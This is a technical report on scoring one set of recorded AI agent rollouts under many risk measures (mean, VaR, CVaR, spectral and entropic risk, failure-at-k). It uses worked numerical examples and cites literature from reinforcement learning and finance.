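# Generalised policy evaluation: scoring one set of rollouts under many risk measures

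## Rollouts, losses and risk measures

Generalised policy evaluation means judging one decision-making system by several criteria, using a single body of evidence about its behaviour, usually a set of recorded runs. For example, a developer who wants to know how safe an AI agent is can let it attempt a task a thousand times and record how much harm each attempt caused. The developer can then calculate the average harm, the average harm in the ten worst attempts, or the share of attempts in which the harm exceeded some threshold, without running the agent again.

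The subject draws on two older fields. Its policies, runs and name come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Most of its measures of bad outcomes come from finance, where analysts developed them for portfolios of investments. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly count rewards, while financial analysts mostly count losses, and this difference causes a good deal of avoidable confusion.

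### Policies, rollouts and losses

A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation $s$, the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that a system takes each available action $a$. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply, so in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the policy as a map from each prompt to a distribution over completions. One run is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the same model can answer the same prompt harmlessly on one run and harmfully on another.

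A rollout is one complete run of a policy, from starting situation to final outcome. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, write a rollout of $H$ steps as a list:

$$\tau = (S_1, A_1, R_1, \; S_2, A_2, R_2, \; \ldots, \; S_{H+1}).$$

In a rollout, the environment supplies a starting state $S_1$, the policy picks an action $A_1$, the environment returns a reward $R_1$ and a new state $S_2$, and so on. A rollout can be a single question and answer for a chatbot, or hundreds of steps for an agent that repairs software.

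A loss $L = \ell(\tau)$ is a number that measures how bad the rollout $\tau$ was. Choosing the function $\ell$ requires a judgement about what counts as harm. Reinforcement learning usually scores a rollout by its return, $Z = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1} R_h$, which adds up the rewards after shrinking later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Larger returns are better, so the simplest way to turn a return into a loss is to negate it, $L = -Z$.

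### Ten rollouts

Suppose a policy has run ten times, with these losses in ascending order:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 20.

Each number can be read as the hours of work needed to repair what an agent broke. In three runs the agent broke nothing, in most of the others it broke little, and in one the damage would take half a working week to repair.

The distribution function of the loss,

$$F(t) = P(L \le t),$$

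is the probability that a rollout's loss is at most $t$. Nobody knows $F$ exactly. The ten rollouts provide an estimate of it, the empirical distribution, which puts a weight of 1/10 on each observed loss. Seven of the ten losses are 2 or less, so the estimate of $F(2)$ is 0.7. The quantile function runs the other way, from a share of rollouts to a loss:

$$q(u) = \min\{t : F(t) \ge u\}.$$

In words, $q(u)$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $u$ of rollouts do not exceed. In the sample $q(0.7)$ is 2.

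The mean is the average of all the quantiles, which for a sample is just the sum of the losses over their number:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \int_0^1 q(u)\,du \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i .$$

For the ten rollouts it is 34/10, or 3.4. The worst loss is 20.

The mean matters most to whoever is responsible for all the repairs over a long period, because if the ten runs are typical, a thousand runs will lose about 3,400 hours. A team that can spare only ten hours before a critical deadline cares more about the worst case, since a single run like the last one would make it miss the deadline. Policies can also match on one number and differ widely on the other. A second policy that loses 3 hours in six runs and 4 hours in the other four has the same mean of 3.4, but never loses more than 4. A third policy with nine perfect runs and one loss of 20 has the same worst case as the first, but a mean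 of only 2.

The mean loss of 3.4 hours does not describe a typical run here. Eight of the ten losses are below it, and one rollout accounts for 20 of the 34 hours. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with methods that train language models under a limit on expected harmfulness. They note that very safe replies can offset harmful ones in the average, so a model can meet the limit and still cause severe harm in rare cases.

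The worst observed loss is also flawed, because it depends on the number of rollouts. More rollouts can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a policy tested on ten thousand rollouts will tend to look worse than an identical policy tested on ten. A measure based on a fixed share of the outcomes, such as the worst 1%, does not have this built-in upward drift.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

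Let $\beta$ be the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes that one wants to look at. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the boundary of that share:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = q(1-\beta).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1} q(u)\,du .$$

At $\beta = 1$ the integral covers every outcome and CVaR equals the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks, CVaR climbs towards the largest possible loss.

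Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst share of cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those same cases. They thought it strange that the finance industry mostly used the minimum, and their objection seems reasonable. If the 20 in the sample became 2,000, the VaR at $\beta = 0.2$ would not change, while the CVaR would grow greatly. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a low CVaR guarantees a low VaR, but not the reverse.

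CVaR has several other names. Acerbi and Tasche prefer "expected shortfall", Rockafellar and Uryasev list "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR", and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) adds "average value at risk". "Average value at risk" is perhaps the most literal, since the integral above averages VaR over every tail fraction from 0 to $\beta$.

In a finite sample, the boundary of the tail can fall between two neighbouring losses. The minimum in the formula for $q$ then gives the lower of the two, whereas Acerbi and Tasche's sample estimator gives the smallest loss inside the tail. For the ten rollouts at $\beta = 0.1$, these values are 5 and 20 respectively. Both choices give the same CVaR.

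Ties are a more serious problem. Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR, and Rockafellar and Uryasev define it that way too, after assuming that the distribution function has no jumps. That assumption often fails in safety tests, where a run may be scored only as pass or fail. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of rollouts, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and set $\beta = 0.01$. The worst 1% of outcomes is then half failures and half passes, so the CVaR is 0.5. But the VaR is 0, and every loss is at least 0, so averaging all losses at or above VaR means averaging over every rollout, which gives 0.005, a hundred times too small. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids the error by subtracting the part of the tie that exceeds the chosen share, and the integral formula gives the same result.

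The definitions above rank the outcomes from all prompts together, because each rollout begins with a draw of the starting situation. Liu and colleagues instead compute the CVaR of the replies to each prompt separately and then average over prompts. If half of all prompts always lead to a loss of 0 and the other half to a loss of 10, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the pooled CVaR is 10 and the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 5. Someone who worries mainly about a few dangerous prompts will want the pooled version.

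A risk measure is a rule $\rho$ that turns a distribution of losses into one number. The mean, variance, VaR and CVaR are all risk measures, as is the failure probability $p = P(L > c) = 1 - F(c)$, the chance that the loss exceeds a threshold $c$.

### Where the name comes from

"Generalised policy evaluation" at first meant something slightly different. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a commute to work that includes a stop for coffee. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. A commuter who has already eaten, and for whom distance matters one and a half times as much as coffee, values the route at $(-1.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 3) + (0 \times 5) = -3$. When the commuter is hungry, food counts as much as coffee, and the value of the same route rises to $-6 + 3 +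 5 = 2$. The second value can be calculated by applying new weights to the same three numbers, without walking the route again.

Barreto and colleagues call this re-scoring of a policy under different preferences generalised policy evaluation. In their group's technical paper, *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (2020), the term means computing one policy's value (its expected return) on a set of tasks, each with its own reward function. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) describes an efficient way to do so. If each old task rewards one of the signals $c_1, \ldots, c_d$, such as distance or coffee quality, and a new task rewards the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i c_i$, then the policy's value on the new task is the same weighted sum of its values on the old ones. The $d$ evaluations therefore cover infinitely many tasks. Evaluating one policy on many tasks is still the common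 meaning of the term in reinforcement learning, used for example in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025).

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from expected values to whole distributions in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their paper is mostly about finding policies that do well on objectives other than the expected return, including CVaR, the probability of a return above a threshold, and the expected squared distance from a target. They also observe briefly that once a policy's return distribution is known, one can apply any number of objective functionals to it. An objective functional is a rule that assigns a number to a distribution. They define generalised policy evaluation in this setting as evaluating one policy under several such functionals, each of which represents a different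 task. From here on, this report uses the term in that sense, with risk measures as the functionals.

The older and newer senses of generalised policy evaluation are easy to confuse, but a spreadsheet with one row per rollout shows the difference. Evaluation in the older sense fills several columns, one for each loss, such as repair hours, money spent and private records leaked. A rollout that is worst in one column may be harmless in another. Evaluation in the newer sense summarises a single column in several ways, for example by taking the mean, VaR and CVaR of repair hours.

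The efficient method from *The Option Keyboard* works for the mean but not for CVaR. Suppose two kinds of damage each cause a loss of 10 hours in one rollout out of ten, but never in the same rollout. Each kind has a mean of 1, and their total has a mean of 2. At $\beta = 0.1$ each kind has a CVaR of 10. Adding the two CVaRs gives 20, but the total has a CVaR of 10 because no rollout loses more than 10 hours. Anyone who may later want to combine losses differently therefore needs to keep the full column of per-rollout losses for each kind, add the columns rollout by rollout, and recompute CVaR from the new totals.

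In related work, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same procedure under the name "off-policy risk assessment". "Off-policy" means that the data may come from a different policy than the one being assessed. The method first estimates the distribution function of a policy's rewards, then computes any collection of risk measures from that one estimate. The 2021 paper deals with single decisions, and the 2022 paper extends the method to rollouts of many steps.

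### Signs and symbols

In this report, outcomes are losses, so larger is worse, and $\beta$ is the share of worst outcomes ($\beta = 0.01$ means the worst 1%). Papers differ on both conventions, and their formulas need converting before they are compared.

| Source | Outcome | Symbol in the source | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | $\beta$, a confidence level such as 0.95 | tail fraction is $1-\beta$ |
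| Acerbi and Tasche | profit | $\alpha$, the tail fraction | replace profit by minus the loss; the result is already a loss |
| Ávila Pires and colleagues | return | $\tau$, the tail fraction | flip the sign of the return and of the result |
| Liu and colleagues | reward | $\alpha$, the tail fraction | flip the sign of the reward and of the result |
| Huang and colleagues (2022) | return | $\alpha$, a confidence level | tail fraction is $1-\alpha$; apply the CVaR formula to losses |

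Confusing returns with losses can turn a risk measure into its opposite. Ávila Pires and colleagues define an "optimistic" CVaR with the same formula as the CVaR above, except for the letter used for the tail fraction. Because their outcomes are returns, it averages the best cases. They suggest it for problems such as the search for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is worth many poor ones. Huang and colleagues' 2021 paper switches conventions, introducing CVaR as the expected return in the lowest $\alpha$ share of outcomes and some pages later giving a formula that averages the highest $1-\alpha$ share.

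### Two kinds of weight

On a finite sample, the mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of the sorted losses. A rollout's rank weight is the weight that a risk measure gives it because of its position in that order. The mean gives each of the ten losses a weight of 1/10, while the maximum gives the largest loss, 20, a weight of 1 and the rest 0. A likelihood ratio is a different kind of weight. It is the probability of a rollout under the policy being evaluated divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and it allows one policy to be evaluated using rollouts from another.

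## Weights by rank: many risk measures from one sorted sample

The simplest way to estimate a risk measure from rollouts is to apply it to their empirical distribution. Prashanth and Bhat (2019) estimate CVaR and several other measures this way in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*. For most commonly used measures, the estimate is a weighted sum of the sorted losses.

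### From a curve to a set of weights

Choose a function $\Psi$ that starts at $\Psi(0) = 0$, ends at $\Psi(1) = 1$ and never falls in between. It defines a risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles:

$$\rho_\Psi = \int_0^1 q(u)\, d\Psi(u).$$

The rise in $\Psi$ between two points is the total weight on the quantiles between them, so quantiles count more where the curve is steeper and not at all where it is flat. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, call a risk measure weighted this way a distortion risk measure and apply it to human ratings of how toxic a language model's replies are.

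Now sort the $n$ observed losses so that $L_{(1)} \le L_{(2)} \le \ldots \le L_{(n)}$. The quantile function of the sample is a staircase, which stays at $L_{(i)}$ while $u$ goes from $(i-1)/n$ to $i/n$. All the weight on that step therefore falls on a single loss, and the integral becomes a sum:

$$\hat\rho_\Psi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\Psi\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - \Psi\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)\right] L_{(i)} .$$

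The term in square brackets is the rank weight. It depends on $\Psi$ and $n$ but not on the losses, so an evaluator can compute all the weights before running any rollouts.

Four choices of $\Psi$ cover the measures that come up most often:

- For the mean, $\Psi(u) = u$. The curve rises steadily and every rollout gets $1/n$.
- For CVaR, $\Psi(u) = \max(0,\, u - (1-\beta))/\beta$. The curve is flat until the worst $\beta$ share begins and then rises steadily.
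- For the expected worst of $k$ runs, $\Psi(u) = u^k$. The worst of $k$ independent runs is at most $t$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(t)^k$. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, list this measure under the name "extremile".
- For VaR, $\Psi$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 1-\beta$. One loss gets all the weight, the one whose rank is $n(1-\beta)$, rounded up if necessary.

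### The ten rollouts again

The table applies these weights to the ten repair times from the previous section, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $k = 2$.

| Rank | Loss | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Worst of two, with replacement | Worst of two, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.067 |
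| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **3.4** | **3** | **12.5** | **5.74** | **6.0** |
| **Sum if the worst loss is 40** | | **5.4** | **3** | **22.5** | **9.54** | **10.0** |

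If the worst loss had been 40 hours instead of 20, each total would rise by 20 times the weight in the rank 10 row. The mean would rise by 2 hours and CVaR by 10. VaR would stay at 3 because its weight in that row is 0, which at least means that a scoring error in the most extreme rollout cannot distort it.

The two columns for the worst of two differ because the weights from $\Psi(u) = u^2$ correspond to drawing one of the ten rollouts at random, putting it back, and drawing again. One time in ten, this picks the same rollout twice, and the "worst of two" is the result of a single run. Two fresh runs of the policy would never overlap in this way, so the estimate is too low on average.

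The remedy is to average over the 45 pairs of different rollouts. The rollout at rank $i$ is the worse member of a pair whenever its partner is one of the $i-1$ rollouts below it, so its weight is $(i-1)/45$. For general $k$ the weight is

$$\binom{i-1}{k-1} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that this estimator is unbiased, or right on average over repeated samples. They use it to train language models on the expected best of $k$ attempts, but the same algebra gives the expected worst of $k$ when the numbers are losses. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is the largest observed loss, so its value comes from a single rollout.

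When $n\beta$ is not a whole number, the CVaR estimate depends on how the weights are set. At $\beta = 0.15$, the tail of the ten-rollout sample contains one and a half rollouts. The formula gives the worst loss a weight of 2/3 and the next a weight of 1/3, for a CVaR of 15. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a system that ranks possible paths for a self-driving car, rounds the number of tail samples up, so it would average the worst two losses and give 12.5. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, suggests taking the weights from the curve's slope at evenly spaced points and rescaling them to sum to 1. His rule puts all the weight on the worst loss and gives 20. The three answers converge as the sample grows, but with ten rollouts the choice of rule affects the estimate more than many real differences between policies do.

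An evaluator can also use curves other than the four above. Pandey and two colleagues used one whose slope grows exponentially towards the worst outcomes. It gives 9.9 on the ten rollouts. In *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019), they simulated traffic on five routes between two points in Chennai. The route with the lowest average delay scored 267 on the mean and 379 on the exponentially weighted measure. Another route had a higher mean, 287, but the lowest weighted score, 362. A driver who cares about bad days should take the second of these routes, and finding this out requires no new simulation.

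This freedom also makes it easy to cheat, because someone with a sorted sample can try many curves and publish the one that makes a favoured policy look best. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company's AI agent is ready to deploy. It requires the company to fix the loss function, the tail level and the acceptable risk before seeing the test results. This rule seems sensible for any evaluation that ends in a decision.

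### Which measures are coherent

Since so many curves are possible, it helps to have some conditions that a reasonable risk measure should meet. Acerbi works with four, which together define a coherent risk measure. He states them for profits, and for losses they become:

- Monotonicity: if one policy never loses more than another in any circumstance, its risk is no higher.
- Translation: adding a fixed 5 hours to every loss adds 5 to the risk.
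- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a total is no more than the sum of the risks of its parts.

Acerbi proved that a rank-weighted measure is coherent exactly when its weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and never decrease from a milder loss to a worse one. Equivalently, the curve $\Psi$ must be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as $u$ rises. *Kernel Based Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019) gives the same condition for distortion measures. Measures that meet this condition are called spectral risk measures, and they include the mean, CVaR, the expected worst of $k$ and the maximum.

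An example with two rollouts shows why the weights must not decrease as losses grow. Suppose one kind of damage causes a loss of 0 hours in the first rollout and 10 in the second, and another kind causes a loss of 10 in the first and 0 in the second. The total is 10 in both rollouts, so its risk is 10. If the larger loss has weight $w$, each kind of damage has a risk of $10w$. Subadditivity requires $20w \ge 10$, so the larger loss must get at least half the weight. Acerbi's general proof applies the same swap to neighbouring parts of the distribution.

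VaR breaks this rule, because it puts all its weight on one loss and none on anything worse. In the earlier example, two kinds of damage each cause a loss of 10 hours in one rollout out of ten, but never in the same rollout. At $\beta = 0.1$ each has a VaR of 0, since nine rollouts in ten are free of it. Together they cause a loss of 10 hours in two rollouts out of ten, so the VaR of the total is 10. If two teams each monitored one kind of damage and reported a VaR of 0, a manager who added the reports would wrongly conclude that the combined risk was also 0. Adding the two CVaRs would give 20, which is too high but errs on the safe side.

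Acerbi's result holds for any number of rollouts, so CVaR computed from ten rollouts is as coherent as CVaR computed from a million. The ten-rollout estimate may still be very inaccurate, as a later section on rare tails explains. Acerbi proves his result for "expected shortfall", which this report calls CVaR. He uses "CVaR" only for the version that goes wrong when losses tie, which is not coherent in general.

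### CVaR as the worst permitted reweighting

There is another way to arrive at CVaR, which starts with no ranks at all. Imagine an adversary who may change how much each rollout counts, in order to make the average loss as large as possible. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and no rollout may weigh more than $1/(n\beta)$. The largest average the adversary can reach is exactly the sample CVaR:

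$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{n\beta}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1.$$

For the ten rollouts at $\beta = 0.2$, the cap is 0.5. The adversary's best strategy is to give the worst rollout as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, until the weight runs out. The losses of 20 and 5 each get a weight of 0.5, for a weighted average of 12.5. At $\beta = 0.15$ the cap is 2/3, and the same strategy gives the 15 found above. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1/n$, the cap is more than 1 and has no effect, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worst rollout.

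In the dual view of CVaR, a CVaR at $\beta = 0.2$ is also the worst possible mean if the mix of outcomes shifts, as long as no outcome becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test. A developer who expects users to bring harder tasks than the testers did may find this reading more useful than the mean of the worst fifth of runs.

The dual view also explains subadditivity. When two kinds of damage have separate CVaRs, the adversary can choose different weights for each. The CVaR of the total uses one set of weights for both, so it cannot exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs. The same reasoning covers any measure that is the largest average over a fixed set of permitted weights. For equally likely outcomes, *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) expresses every coherent measure that depends only on the sorted losses as a maximum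 over combinations of simpler rank-based measures.

Prashanth and Bhat define CVaR by a minimum instead of a maximum. In the notation used here, their sample version is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta = \min_{\xi} \left\{ \xi + \frac{1}{n\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(L_i - \xi,\, 0) \right\}.$$

The two formulas agree because every $\xi$ gives an upper bound on the average loss the adversary can achieve, and the adversary reaches the lowest of these bounds. The weights sum to 1, so any permitted average equals $\xi + \sum_i w_i (L_i - \xi)$. Dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to the cap cannot make this smaller, and the result is the expression in braces. The bound is lowest when $\xi$ is VaR. For the ten rollouts, VaR is 3 and the expression is $3 + (2 + 17)/2 = 12.5$, compared with 17 at $\xi = 0$.

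### Measures that are not rank-weighted sums

Some common measures do not fit the scheme, although we can still calculate them from the same ten numbers. One is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 32.84 for the ten rollouts. Doubling every loss doubles any rank-weighted sum but quadruples the variance, so no choice of $\Psi$ can produce the variance.

Variance is also a poor measure of harm on its own. A policy that loses 20 hours every time has a variance of 0. Adding a measure of spread to the mean is more sensible, but it can still break monotonicity. Suppose one policy always loses 10 hours, while another loses 10 hours in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second is never worse, yet its mean plus its standard deviation is $9 + 3 = 12$, compared with 10 for the first. *RiSE-Drive* ranks driving paths by a combination of mean, CVaR and spread,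 so its score could in principle violate monotonicity in the same way if the spread term has a large coefficient.

Entropic risk takes a different approach and passes each loss through an exponential before averaging:

$$\rho_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta} \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\theta L_i} \right), \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The entropic risk approaches the mean loss as $\theta$ shrinks to 0 and the maximum loss as $\theta$ grows. At $\theta = 0.1$ it is 5.90 for the ten rollouts, and it rises to 18.76 if the worst loss is 40 instead of 20.

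The exponential makes a loss's influence depend on its size as well as its rank. Adding a small amount to one loss raises entropic risk by that amount times $e^{\theta L_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta L_j}$. For the worst rollout, this factor is 0.41 when the loss is 20 and 0.84 when it is 40. Under CVaR at $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 0.5 in both cases.

Entropic risk also has a dual view. The adversary may now choose any weights, but it maximises the weighted average loss minus a penalty that grows as the weights move away from equal. The penalty is $1/\theta$ times $\sum_i w_i \log(n w_i)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights. In the ten rollouts, the adversary's best choice raises the average loss to 9.27 with a penalty of 3.37, so the entropic risk is 5.90.

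However, entropic risk is not coherent. If every loss in the sample doubles while $\theta$ stays at 0.1, the risk rises from 5.90 to 19.11, not to 11.80. Switching from hours to half-hours doubles every loss, so $\theta$ has to be halved. Entropic risk does satisfy the weaker condition of convexity, which means that the risk of a half-and-half blend of two losses is at most the average of their risks.

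*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the opposite purpose. It applies the formula to rewards, so the exponential emphasises the best outcomes and encourages a model to look for unusual solutions. In a toy problem with 100 options, a policy that began near an option worth 0.6 got stuck there when it maximised the average reward, but found the best option, worth 1.0, when the formula's parameter was 4 or more.

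Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles, transforms each outcome according to its size and then applies rank weights. The weighting formula for losses that Prashanth and Bhat quote gives the worst of ten losses a weight of 0.17 and the mildest 0.23. People apparently overweight both extremes. The measure may predict how the public will react to an AI system's record, but its weights do not meet the condition for coherence.

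### The chance of at least one failure in k runs

Many safety tests record only whether a run passed or failed. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the expected worst loss in $k$ independent runs is the chance that at least one fails, $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p is the chance that a single run fails. This is often the number that matters to a user, who will run an agent many times and may be unable to undo even one failure.

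If $c$ of $n$ rollouts fail, the obvious estimate of $1 - (1-p)^k$ replaces $p$ with $c/n$. For 3 failures in 100 rollouts and $k = 10$, it is $1 - 0.97^{10} = 0.263$. As with the worst of two, this is equivalent to drawing the $k$ rollouts with replacement, and the estimate is too low on average.

To remove the bias, consider every way of choosing $k$ different rollouts from the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain no failures. Each group is a fair sample of $k$ independent runs, so the share of groups with at least one failure is an unbiased estimate:

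$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

In the example most of the factors cancel, leaving

$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} = 0.273 .$$

Researchers who test coding models use the same formula, with successes in place of failures, to compute pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that pass@k is the expected best of $k$ when scores are only 0 or 1.

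The bias also affects a popular measure of reliability, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. The simple estimate $(1 - c/n)^k$ overstates this chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analyse the unbiased estimator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials per task, reports the simple estimate because the unbiased one is 0 whenever a task has fewer than $k$ successes. For example, with one failure in 20 trials and $k = 20$, the estimated chance of at least one failure is 1 using the unbiased estimator and 0.64 using the simple one. For safety purposes, the unbiased estimate still seems the better default when $n$ is much larger than $k$, since the simple one makes agents look more reliable than they are.

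The unbiased formula requires $k \le n$, and no other formula is unbiased for every $p$ when $k > n$. For example, with $n = 1$ and $k = 2$, an estimator returns one number if the run fails and another if it passes, so its average is linear in $p$. The target, $1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$, is quadratic, so the two cannot be equal for every $p$. In general, the average of any estimator based on $n$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, while the target has degree $k$. Walder and Karkhanis derive this restriction from a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov.

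Some evaluators accidentally bypass the limit by counting something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes two coding agents that each submitted one program. One program passed 4 of its 10 unit tests, and the other passed 2 of 5. Code that treats each unit test as a separate attempt gives the agents pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1. But each agent made only one attempt, so there is no unbiased estimate of pass@5 for either.

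Even with enough runs, it matters whether the $k$ runs are on the same task. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of requests and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest, so its overall success rate is 35%. For two runs on separately drawn requests, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.35^2$, or about 0.88. For two runs on the same request, it is 0.81, because failures cluster on the hard task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared difficulty of this kind can never lower the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. To measure reliability over repeated attempts at one task, an evaluator should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and average the results.

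## Which questions the distribution of outcomes can answer

Every measure in the previous section depends only on the list of final losses. Shuffling the ten repair times and deleting the rest of the logs would not change the mean, VaR, CVaR or entropic risk. Some questions about a policy do require the rest of the logs, so it helps to identify those questions before deciding what to record.

### Law invariance

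A risk measure $\rho$ is law invariant if it gives the same number to any two losses that have the same distribution:

$$P(L \le t) = P(L' \le t) \text{ for every } t \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \rho(L) = \rho(L').$$

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution, or "law", of the loss. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, justify this condition on the statistical ground that the distribution is all anyone can infer from observing a random loss. Most risk measures meet the condition. According to *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (2020), this is why financial analysts can simulate losses, estimate their distribution and plug the estimate into whichever of these measures they like. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) proves that plugging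 in the estimate also preserves coherence for law-invariant measures in general.

A measure can fail the condition for ordinary reasons. Suppose a company cares twice as much about damage on payroll day. Two policies with identical distributions of repair hours then carry different risks if one does more of its damage on that day. The company can fix this by changing the loss function to count payroll-day repair hours double before sorting the losses. This fix does not work for the nested measures described below.

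### Pass/fail scores leave only one number to estimate

If each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the failure probability $p$ determines the whole distribution. Every law-invariant measure is then a function of $p$. For CVaR the function is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min\left(\frac{p}{\beta},\, 1\right).$$

When $p$ is at least $\beta$, the worst $\beta$ share of runs are all failures, so their average loss is 1. When $p$ is smaller, failures make up a fraction $p/\beta$ of that share and passes make up the rest, so the average loss is $p/\beta$. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity to show that a classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR if it always gives the same answer to the same input.

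When a run's loss is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, CVaR can hide differences in the failure probability $p$. At $\beta = 0.01$, a policy that fails in 2% of runs and one that fails in 40% both have a CVaR of 1. VaR hides more of them, because it is 1 if $p$ exceeds $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls the general phenomenon "criterion collapse" and proves that the policy with the lowest failure probability also does at least as well as any other on quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk. Variance is an exception because it equals $p(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises above one half.

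Tail measures add information once the scores record severity. Suppose one policy loses 1 hour in 10% of runs and another loses 10 hours in 1% of runs. Both lose 0.1 hours per run on average. A pass/fail score favours the second policy, which fails a tenth as often, while CVaR at $\beta = 0.01$ favours the first, with a loss of 1 hour against 10. Grading severity takes graders more time but requires no extra rollouts, and anyone who plans to report a tail measure should probably do it.

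### Runs or prompts

A distribution of losses also depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a test has 100 equally common prompts. Model A fails on each prompt 1% of the time. Model B always fails on one prompt and never fails on the others. If each run is one outcome, both models have a failure rate of 0.01, so every law-invariant measure gives them the same value.

An evaluator can instead treat each prompt as one outcome, with the prompt's failure rate as its loss. The worst 1% of prompts is then a single prompt, with a failure rate of 0.01 for model A and 1 for model B. A third option is to average the per-prompt CVaRs, as Liu and colleagues do.

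| Measure, with $\beta = 0.01$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all runs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR over all runs | 1 | 1 |
| Mean failure rate of the worst 1% of prompts | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average of the per-prompt CVaRs | 1 | 0.01 |

The last two rows rank the models in opposite orders, although "CVaR by prompt" could fairly describe either. Model B is worse if an attacker can find the bad prompt and send it repeatedly. It is also easier to repair, because the developer can find that prompt too. Computing either row requires more than the losses, so the records must show which prompt each run came from.

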